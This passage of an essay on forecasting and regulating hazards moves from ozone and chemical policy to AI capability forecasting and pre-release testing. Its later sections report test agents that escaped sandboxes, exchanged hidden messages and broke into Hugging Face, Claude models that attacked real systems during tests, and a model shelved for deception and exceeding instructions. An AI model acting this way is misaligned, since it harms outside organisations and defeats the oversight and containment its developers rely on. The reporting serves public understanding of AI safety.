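Some of that damage was to people's health, and no treaty can reverse it. In 1996 Harry Slaper and colleagues at the Dutch public health institute estimated how each version of the rules would affect skin cancer rates in the United States and north-western Europe. With no limits, new cases a year would have quadrupled by 2100, and under the 1987 treaty alone they would have doubled. Under the 1992 rules, the increase would peak at almost 10 per cent around 2060. This peak comes long after the ozone layer was at its thinnest because skin cancer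 develops slowly. The estimates assume that people do not change how much time they spend in the sun. They suggest that the later tightening was at least as important as the original agreement, and that many people will develop cancers that an earlier phase-out would have prevented.

CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. NOAA's 2022 assessment estimates that the treaty avoids 0.5 to 1 °C of warming by mid-century, compared with a future in which emissions kept growing by about 3 per cent a year. But the CFCs already released continue to warm the planet, and more will leak from old equipment and foam.

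Enforcement has needed constant measurement. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, when there should have been almost no new production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. According to the 2022 assessment, gaps in the monitoring network would prevent scientists from locating a source this way in many regions. In November 2026, members discussed new stations but could not agree on how to run them.

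One of the forecasts behind the treaty has also proved wrong. Members exempted chemicals that factories use up as feedstock, the raw material for other products. The exemption rested on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent would escape, as Reimann, Western and colleagues explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026). About 3.6 per cent now escapes, and feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to *Repair delayed* (2026), Down To Earth's report on the study. These emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. That date seems to refer to chlorine levels, which take longer to return to normal than ozone does. Members postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

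### Predicting harm from a molecule's structure

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company in the United States must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new industrial chemical in quantity. It must submit any test results it already has, but the law does not require it to run tests beforehand. A 2005 Government Accountability Office report found that only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety data.

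EPA scientists predict a chemical's behaviour from its structure. They look for tested chemicals with similar structures and use models that relate features of a molecule to properties such as solubility and toxicity. The European Community instead required companies to submit a basic set of test results before they sold a new chemical. In a joint study in the early 1990s, EPA scientists made such predictions for 144 chemicals, and the two authorities compared them with the European test data.

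The accuracy varied with the property. The EPA's methods were good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly in the environment, but worse at identifying those that break down readily. Regulators may therefore worry about a chemical that would soon disappear, though this is usually less serious than overlooking one that persists. The study concluded that some selective testing would improve the American process. The comparison could check only the properties that the European tests covered, and those tests provided little information about cancer or other slow harms.

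Since 2016, a company has had to wait for the EPA to decide on the risk. Before then, it could go ahead if the agency did nothing for 90 days. Congress made a similar change for drugs in 1962.

A notice about CFC-12 in 1930 would probably have passed review. Structural prediction works by comparison with known harms, and nobody then knew of a chemical that destroyed ozone. But a careful reviewer might have noticed that the gas was extremely stable and that every spray can would release all of its contents into the air. This would have suggested that any harm would be hard to undo, though nobody could have said what the harm would be. That would have been a poor reason to ban CFCs from refrigerators, where they replaced gases that killed people, but a better reason to keep them out of hairspray.

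### How often early warnings are wrong

Persistence is weak evidence of danger, so a regulator who acts on it will sometimes restrict a harmless product. Critics of precaution say this happens often. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested that claim in a chapter of *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013. The chapter was based on work from 2007.

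They searched the literature on science and policy, and asked experts on regulation, for cases that somebody had called a false alarm. This gave them 88 cases. They counted one as genuine only if a government had acted to prevent a harm and later evidence showed that the action had been unnecessary. Only four qualified:

- American restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, which caused bladder tumours in rats through a process that does not occur in people
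- the mass vaccination of more than 40 million Americans in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came
- measures against a feared return of southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease that had damaged the US harvest in 1970
- limits on irradiated food, as far as they were meant to protect consumers' health.

In many of the other 84 cases, the risk turned out to be real. In others, scientists were still unsure, or no government had regulated the alleged risk. Some critics had defined the risk too narrowly, for example by considering only one of several possible harms. Some cases were disputes about whether a remedy had created new risks.

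Many of the cases came from people trying to show that precaution goes wrong, so one would expect their lists to contain many false alarms. Few of the cases held up as false alarms, which is good evidence against the best-known anecdotes. It is much weaker evidence about early warnings in general, because Hansen and Tickner did not start from a representative sample of warnings. If scientists issued 1,000 warnings, 900 of them wrong, and governments acted only on the 50 with the best evidence, a study of regulatory mistakes might find very few despite the 900 false warnings.

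The definition also makes a false alarm hard to confirm. As with recombinant DNA, no number of studies can prove complete safety, so a mistaken warning may stay in the "unsure" group indefinitely. A ban can make this worse by leaving researchers with no users to study. Counting cases also leaves out cost. A rule that requires enormous spending on a real but tiny risk does not count as a false alarm, although it may do more harm than the restrictions on saccharin did.

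Both authors favour precaution and had to use judgement to sort the cases, so other reviewers might reasonably have classified some of the unsettled ones differently. The result also depends on when someone sorts them. In 1984, when the predicted ozone loss had fallen to a few per cent and no hole had yet been reported, a critic could plausibly have listed the American ban on CFC spray cans as a false alarm.

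## Forecasting an AI model's abilities before training it

Like the EPA's chemists, a company planning a new AI model can judge it by comparison, using smaller models it has trained in the same way. From these, the company can forecast the new model's average error very accurately, but it can predict much less reliably whether the model will be able to break into a computer network or help somebody make a weapon.

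### Scaling laws

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage developers call pretraining. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and its error, or loss, is high when it gave the actual next word a low probability. Pretraining has traditionally used most of the computing power in a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model.

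Around 2020, researchers found that the loss falls smoothly as computing power grows, roughly according to

L(C) = L₀ + aC⁻ᵇ.

C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large C became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers choose a and b, both positive, to fit their results. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

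log(L − L₀) = log a − b log C.

A developer trains several small models, draws the line through their results and extends it to the planned size.

Suppose that b is 0.05. Ten times as much computing power then multiplies the avoidable part of the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89, and ten thousand times as much multiplies it by 0.63. If b were really 0.055, the last figure would be 0.60, so a moderate mistake in fitting the line hardly affects the forecast. But a scaling law is only an observed regularity, and no established theory guarantees that the line continues.

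OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of computer code. The prediction was very accurate. OpenAI made it shortly after GPT-4's training began, but without using any results from that training.

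OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on part of a programming test called HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method depends on estimating how often each small model solves a problem, so it works only for problems that even the small models sometimes solve. A safety team would most want forecasts for the problems that no small model can solve yet.

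A task called Hindsight Neglect describes a bet and asks whether taking it was a good decision, in cases where the outcome suggests the wrong answer. Before GPT-4, larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones. Extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did better.

### Sudden abilities

The loss is an average over every kind of text. A model can lower it by getting better at grammar, football results or organic chemistry, and the average does not show which. Very little of the text involves dangerous skills, so a large improvement in one of them may barely change the loss.

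In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that small models lacked and large ones had, such as multi-digit arithmetic. Scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that such abilities are hard to forecast because all the smaller models look the same.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of this suddenness came from the scoring. An arithmetic test that requires the exact answer gives no credit for getting most of the digits right. When Schaeffer's team counted the wrong digits instead, scores improved gradually.

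Gradual progress can look sudden. Suppose, for example, that a task has 20 steps, a model must get every step right, and each new model makes half as many mistakes per step as the last.

| Model | Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 10% | 12% |
| 4 | 5% | 36% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 60% |

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is encouraging for forecasters, because someone who measured the mistakes per step could have predicted model 5's performance. But the harm depends on the last column, since an attacker who gets 18 of 20 steps right has not broken into anything. The danger can therefore still arrive within a few generations of models. Forecasters also have to know the steps beforehand, which is easy for arithmetic and hard for planning a cyberattack.

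Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that a model puts on the wrong choices. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30 per cent. If it spreads the other 70 per cent evenly over three wrong answers, the right one is its top choice and it gets the question right, but if one wrong answer gets 40 per cent, it fails. A forecast of the score therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong answer as well as that of the right one.

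### Forecasts from models that fail the test

If small models score zero on a test, researchers can make it easier until the models score above zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) did this by giving models part of the solution. One version gives the model the beginning of a worked answer, another gives it the whole answer with some words hidden, and a third mixes the model's predictions for each word with those of a stronger "teacher" model. The researchers can adjust the amount of help continuously, from none to nearly the whole solution.

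They found that more help raises a model's score in much the same way as more computing power does. That let them fit one S-shaped curve to both:

accuracy ≈ σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃).

Here H is the amount of help, C is now the logarithm of computing power, the β's are fitted numbers, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The full version also allows for scores that level off above 0 or below 1. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

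The researchers tested this on school mathematics problems, using a series of models that differed mainly in size. Without hints, models scored close to zero until they reached about 10²² training operations. A law fitted to models with at most 10²⁰ operations predicted the 25.9 per cent score of a model with a thousand times as many to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models with up to 10²² operations reduced the error by only one point. Across several families of models and harder tests, using hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

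This is the most promising method so far for the cases that matter to safety, and van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that it could help safety teams anticipate dangerous abilities. But it requires correct solutions to the test problems, or a teacher that can solve them. A company could write solutions for known laboratory procedures or old software flaws, but not for an attack that nobody has thought of. The researchers have also not yet tried the method on long tasks in which a model uses a computer.

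Other research forecasts behaviours that are rare rather than absent. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that each of many requests would make a model do something harmful, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probability rose predictably with the number of requests, which made it possible to forecast results for up to 1,000 times as many. Unlike the 3/n formula for drug trials, which counts only failures, this method also uses requests that came close to causing one. Because it needs a finished model, it can help a company decide whether to release a model but not whether to train it.

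### Gains after pretraining

In 2023, a forecast based on pretraining covered most of a model's important abilities. OpenAI found that training after pretraining had little effect on GPT-4's exam results and, on average, made no difference on multiple-choice questions. Since then, developers have obtained large gains in two other ways.

Post-training is any training that follows pretraining. In the most productive form, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and the developer reinforces whatever led to correct ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that progress had recently sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which post-training brought out hidden abilities, so that models with similar amounts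 of training computation performed very differently. It therefore estimates what the best models of a given size can do, which is more useful for safety than estimating what the average model can do.

Developers and users can also spend more computing power when a model answers a question. They may let it reason for longer or try many times. Suppose a model finds a way into a network in 2 per cent of attempts. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

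1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Anyone can tell when a break-in has worked, so an attacker loses little by failing and can keep trying. A company that correctly forecast, before training, that a model would succeed in 2 per cent of attempts would still have badly underestimated the danger.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on the importance of gains from post-training and from computing power used to run the model, and concludes that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete. Forecasts based only on that scale have the same weakness, because the size of a training run does little to predict how much post-training the company will do a year later or how much computing power a customer will buy.

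### METR's time horizons

Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by extrapolating from the results of finished models, which already reflect post-training. The most widely used series of such results comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

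METR reported in March 2025 that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the best public models at up to 27 hours. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

27 × 2^(t/d) hours.

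| Months later | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 hours | 36 hours |
| 6 | 86 hours | 49 hours |
| 12 | 272 hours | 89 hours |

After six months, the faster trend leads to tasks of about two working weeks, and the slower trend to tasks of just over one working week.

Suppose a company plans to better protect its models from theft before they can do 80 hours of work, and the new security will take nine months to build. On the slower trend, the models reach 80 hours in 11 months, so the security is ready two months early. On the faster trend, they reach it in less than six months, and the security is more than three months late. If the company notices its mistake after a model has finished training, it must either hold the model back or use it without the planned protection.

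The forecast also depends on an uncertain starting point. According to METR (2026), the mix of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. An error that large would shift the forecast date of any threshold by one doubling time. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its set that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

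Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data allowing for such errors, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent, although the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time depends far more on the period chosen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

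Some doublings of task length are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Models may therefore have passed through this range unusually fast. But the best models had reached time horizons of about an hour by early 2025, so this cannot explain how fast they have improved since then.

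A more serious objection is that most real work differs from METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' work. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR figures from scores on another index. However, METR has also found that models are weaker where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, although newer models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it.

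How reassuring this is depends on the danger. METR's trend is probably a fair guide to a model's ability to break into computers, because that task has a clear test of success. It is a weaker guide to a model's ability to run a research programme or a long campaign of deception.

AI models may also change the pace of progress by contributing to the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR estimated that abilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. If so, forecasts based on past doubling times may underestimate how fast abilities will advance.

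### How forecasters have done

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked quite well.

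| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, August 2025: 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
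| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the other forecasters did, but his forecast for FrontierMath was still far off. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If progress multiplies scores, rising from 2 to 4 per cent takes as much progress as rising from 10 to 20, so a model that solves few problems may be close to solving many.

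These misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most concern mathematics and programming, and a single surprise, that the faster trend continued, could explain nearly all of them. Forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output so far. Todd's own forecast of AI companies' revenue may turn out too high.

People have also expected too much of new models. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen reasonably good arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month, and METR estimated its time horizon at a little over two hours, later revised to about three and a half.

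A forecast can look wrong at first and better later. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model had reached 12 hours, and by March Cotra, who had joined METR, thought the forecast was much too low. METR's November estimate was 27 hours. It was based on new and harder tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the January forecast now looks fairly good.

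### What a developer can state before training

Before a training run begins, a developer can state how much computing power the run will use, what loss it expects, and what scores it expects on named tests, with a margin of error. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register such predictions before large runs and hoped others would too. Registering forecasts takes little effort, and outsiders can compare them with the results to judge how much to trust later ones.

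A single number would be a misleading forecast of a dangerous ability. A company planning a model for six months' time could say that it expects a time horizon of 49 to 86 hours, and that measurement error might double the upper figure. It would then prepare safeguards for 172 hours. If progress turned out slow, as it did in the first half of 2025 compared with the boldest expectations, the company would have put some safeguards in place before it needed them, but better security would still be useful for the next model.

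No developer can responsibly promise that a model larger than any before it will lack a particular dangerous ability. In 1946, physicists used pessimistic assumptions to assess whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. A developer that was equally pessimistic about how much post-training and computation at answer time could add to a model's abilities would often have to conclude that the model might be dangerous. The promise is more reasonable for a model that uses less computing power and no better methods than one that testers have already examined thoroughly.

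A developer can, however, state in advance which test results would make it pause training, and commit to testing saved copies of the model during the run. Each forecast then has to be right only until the next test, which covers a far smaller change than the thousandfold jump from a small model to a large one.

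## Testing AI models before release

Most safety checks on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, come after training and before release. The developer can then measure the finished model's abilities instead of forecasting them. In September 2026, such tests led OpenAI to cancel the release of a new model. But earlier that year, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers.

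### How a dangerous-capability test works

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. Tests of whether a model can break into computers are among the easiest to score, because a program can check whether the break-in worked.

Testers first choose a harm that worries them and then set tasks that require the skills needed to cause it. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for instance, they hide secret information (the flag) on another machine and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the company's first cybersecurity tests to February 2025, when the company used a set of 40 such challenges. ExploitGym, a harder test that OpenAI was using in 2026, has 898 tasks.

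The testers remove many of the protections that the released version will have, such as separate programs that block dangerous requests, because a refusal would hide an ability that a criminal might later unlock. They also give the model tools and plenty of computing power. A success proves that the model has the ability, but even with this help, a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time.

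Testers measure the protections separately, by trying to trick the model into giving forbidden help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which the company released that September, refused 91.5 per cent of such requests about cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. As with repeated attempts at a break-in, persistence helps. Somebody who made ten independent attempts would get past Astra's refusals at least once with probability

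1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would be 0.995. The true risk is probably lower, because real attempts resemble one another and OpenAI has other defences if the model fails to refuse.

### Capability thresholds

A test score does not tell a company what to do, so the leading developers have written capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. OpenAI's rules, which it calls the Preparedness Framework, include a "High" level and a "Critical" one. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

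- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test in which models develop attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found working attacks on both.

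These results still left room for judgement, since the framework does not specify how many systems count as "many". Crossing the threshold still allowed release, but it required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, both during development and before release, until they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards met this standard. It planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first.

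OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided whether its own safeguards were good enough. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX airliners, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

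There is some evidence that a company will apply such a rule against its own interests. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risks. But OpenAI acted just after a serious and very public failure. Its competitor Anthropic was under less pressure. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

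### When each rule applies

Three sets of rules now stand behind these company policies, and they take effect at different moments.

| Rule | Before release | At release | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Notify the Commission once a large enough training run is foreseen; assess risks during development | Report on the model's risks and safeguards | The European Commission can demand information, restrict sales and impose fines |
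| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; assess the risks of internal use | Publish a report on the model | The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord | Monitor abilities and behaviour during training | Continue the same monitoring | None |

The EU AI Act applies earliest in a model's development. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Because companies reserve computing power well ahead, this duty can arise before training begins, but the developer does not have to wait for an answer. Under the voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, companies should assess a model's risks throughout its life, including during development. But the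 Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it is unclear how much of early development the Act still covers as a result.

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from their internal use of models. They must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

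California's SB 53 lets AI companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives the government some means of checking it. State officials cannot refuse permission for a release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as meant to produce evidence for later laws. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" over when to act, which is essentially the Collingridge dilemma. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

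The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers training as well as deployment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor that checks them too, and an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

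*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. The auditors' findings have no deadline, so a company could meet every deadline and release several models before an auditor finishes examining one.

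The American government also tests some models itself, again by agreement. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies will give early versions of their models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict federal review is. In September a group of advocates had to ask the president to publish the voluntary framework behind the June executive order (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

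Anthropic, one of the companies these rules govern, considers them too weak. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer sufficient and that governments should be able to block the deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Developers would also have to hire independent evaluators and protect their models from theft. Even under this proposal, the decision to block a model would come after it had been trained.

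### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Deception and overstepping do the most damage in such tasks because nobody is watching each step.

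Tests on the finished model, run before any customer had used it, showed that it behaved worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. A forecast would probably have missed this problem. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described Astra as its most aligned model to date, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched what its developers intended, so anyone extrapolating from that would have expected its successor to behave at least as well.

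OpenAI also lost fairly little by stopping the release, since it put out another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. A company that can offer a replacement within weeks can cancel a product more easily than one that has spent years developing it, as Merck had with Vioxx.

Still, the public has only OpenAI's account of how far the model fell short, and no outside body had the power to stop OpenAI from releasing it. The decision also affected only whether customers would get the model, which already existed on OpenAI's computers when the tests found the problem.

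### Break-ins during testing

Two months before that cancellation, OpenAI's tests themselves caused harm. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it was running the ExploitGym test in July on several models in "sandboxes", virtual computers that are supposed to be isolated from the outside world. Each model worked as an agent, which means that it pursued a task by itself using computer tools. The agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data.

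The agents were looking for a way to pass the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution, but the agents rarely gave up. Although they were supposed to work separately, agents found a way to leave one another messages, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed in those messages were among the 198. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was wrong and took no part, but enough others continued to keep it going.

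Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered accounts at other companies and part of OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

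The warning signs had begun about eight weeks before OpenAI stopped the tests:

- In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue.
- On 5 July the security team opened an investigation. It closed some of the routes the agents had used, and the tests resumed. The people in charge did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May.
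- By 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.
- On 19 July a new alarm led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests.

OpenAI already had tools that could have prevented most of this. It used programs to monitor the models' written reasoning in much of its other internal work, but not in these tests. When it later ran its current monitor on the records, the monitor flagged activity from more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In a reconstruction of the test, adding the instructions and software used in customers' versions reduced attacks on surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100.

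OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. An outside firm that ran some of the tests had left its machines connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding, although the instructions told the models they had no connection. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's working data. In another, a model published harmful software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

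The three Claude models involved behaved differently when they encountered signs that their targets were real. The oldest continued its attack. The second noticed the signs but reasoned that it must still be in a simulation. The newest, a research prototype, stopped. Anthropic found this progression somewhat encouraging but warned that three incidents cannot establish a trend. By the end of September, Mascellino had counted four cases at Anthropic, and Meta had disclosed one.

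Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If the failures had been random, a company that made only 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one. The rate depends heavily on the faulty connection, so it does not describe how Claude behaves in general. Any run that revealed rare behaviour could also have harmed someone outside the test.

Both companies had a sensible reason to turn off protections: they wanted to measure what the models could do. Without those protections, testers depend entirely on containment, which they have to build before they know how capable the model is. An evaluation before testing could have helped, even without an accurate forecast. The testers were checking whether a model could break into computers, so they only had to assume that it might be able to and prepare the sandbox accordingly.

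### The European Commission's response

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over such models in August 2026, and these incidents were the first real test of those powers. The office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information on security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, adds that the office had already found insufficient the documents that the companies volunteered. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

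By 6 December the European Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It could open formal investigations that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports a dispute over whether the Act applies at all. The companies' best argument is the exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so by this argument the exemption might cover it forever. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess the risks that may arise from developing them, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The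 exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions", but lawmakers had deliberate trials in mind, and it is uncertain whether the phrase covers an agent that was supposed to stay in a simulation.

The investigation comes too late to protect Hugging Face. A fine could still persuade other developers to secure their tests, and it would settle whether European law protects outsiders from unreleased models.

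California's law covers internal use more clearly, but its definitions might exclude an incident like the break-ins, which killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. A developer must report certain kinds of deception by a model even when no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### Internal use, theft and later changes

Even perfectly contained tests would leave several dangers uncovered, and the largest is internal deployment. A model can write code, run experiments and help train the next model, so its developer has a reason to start using it well before release. Employees may also give the model more access to sensitive systems than any customer would get. A test scheduled just before release would miss this earlier use.

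For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI moved one of its checks earlier by introducing an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before anyone uses it internally. OpenAI also monitors the models' reasoning and actions while they work. The evaluation requirement resembles the permission that drug companies need before a trial on people, but OpenAI itself decides whether to grant that permission.

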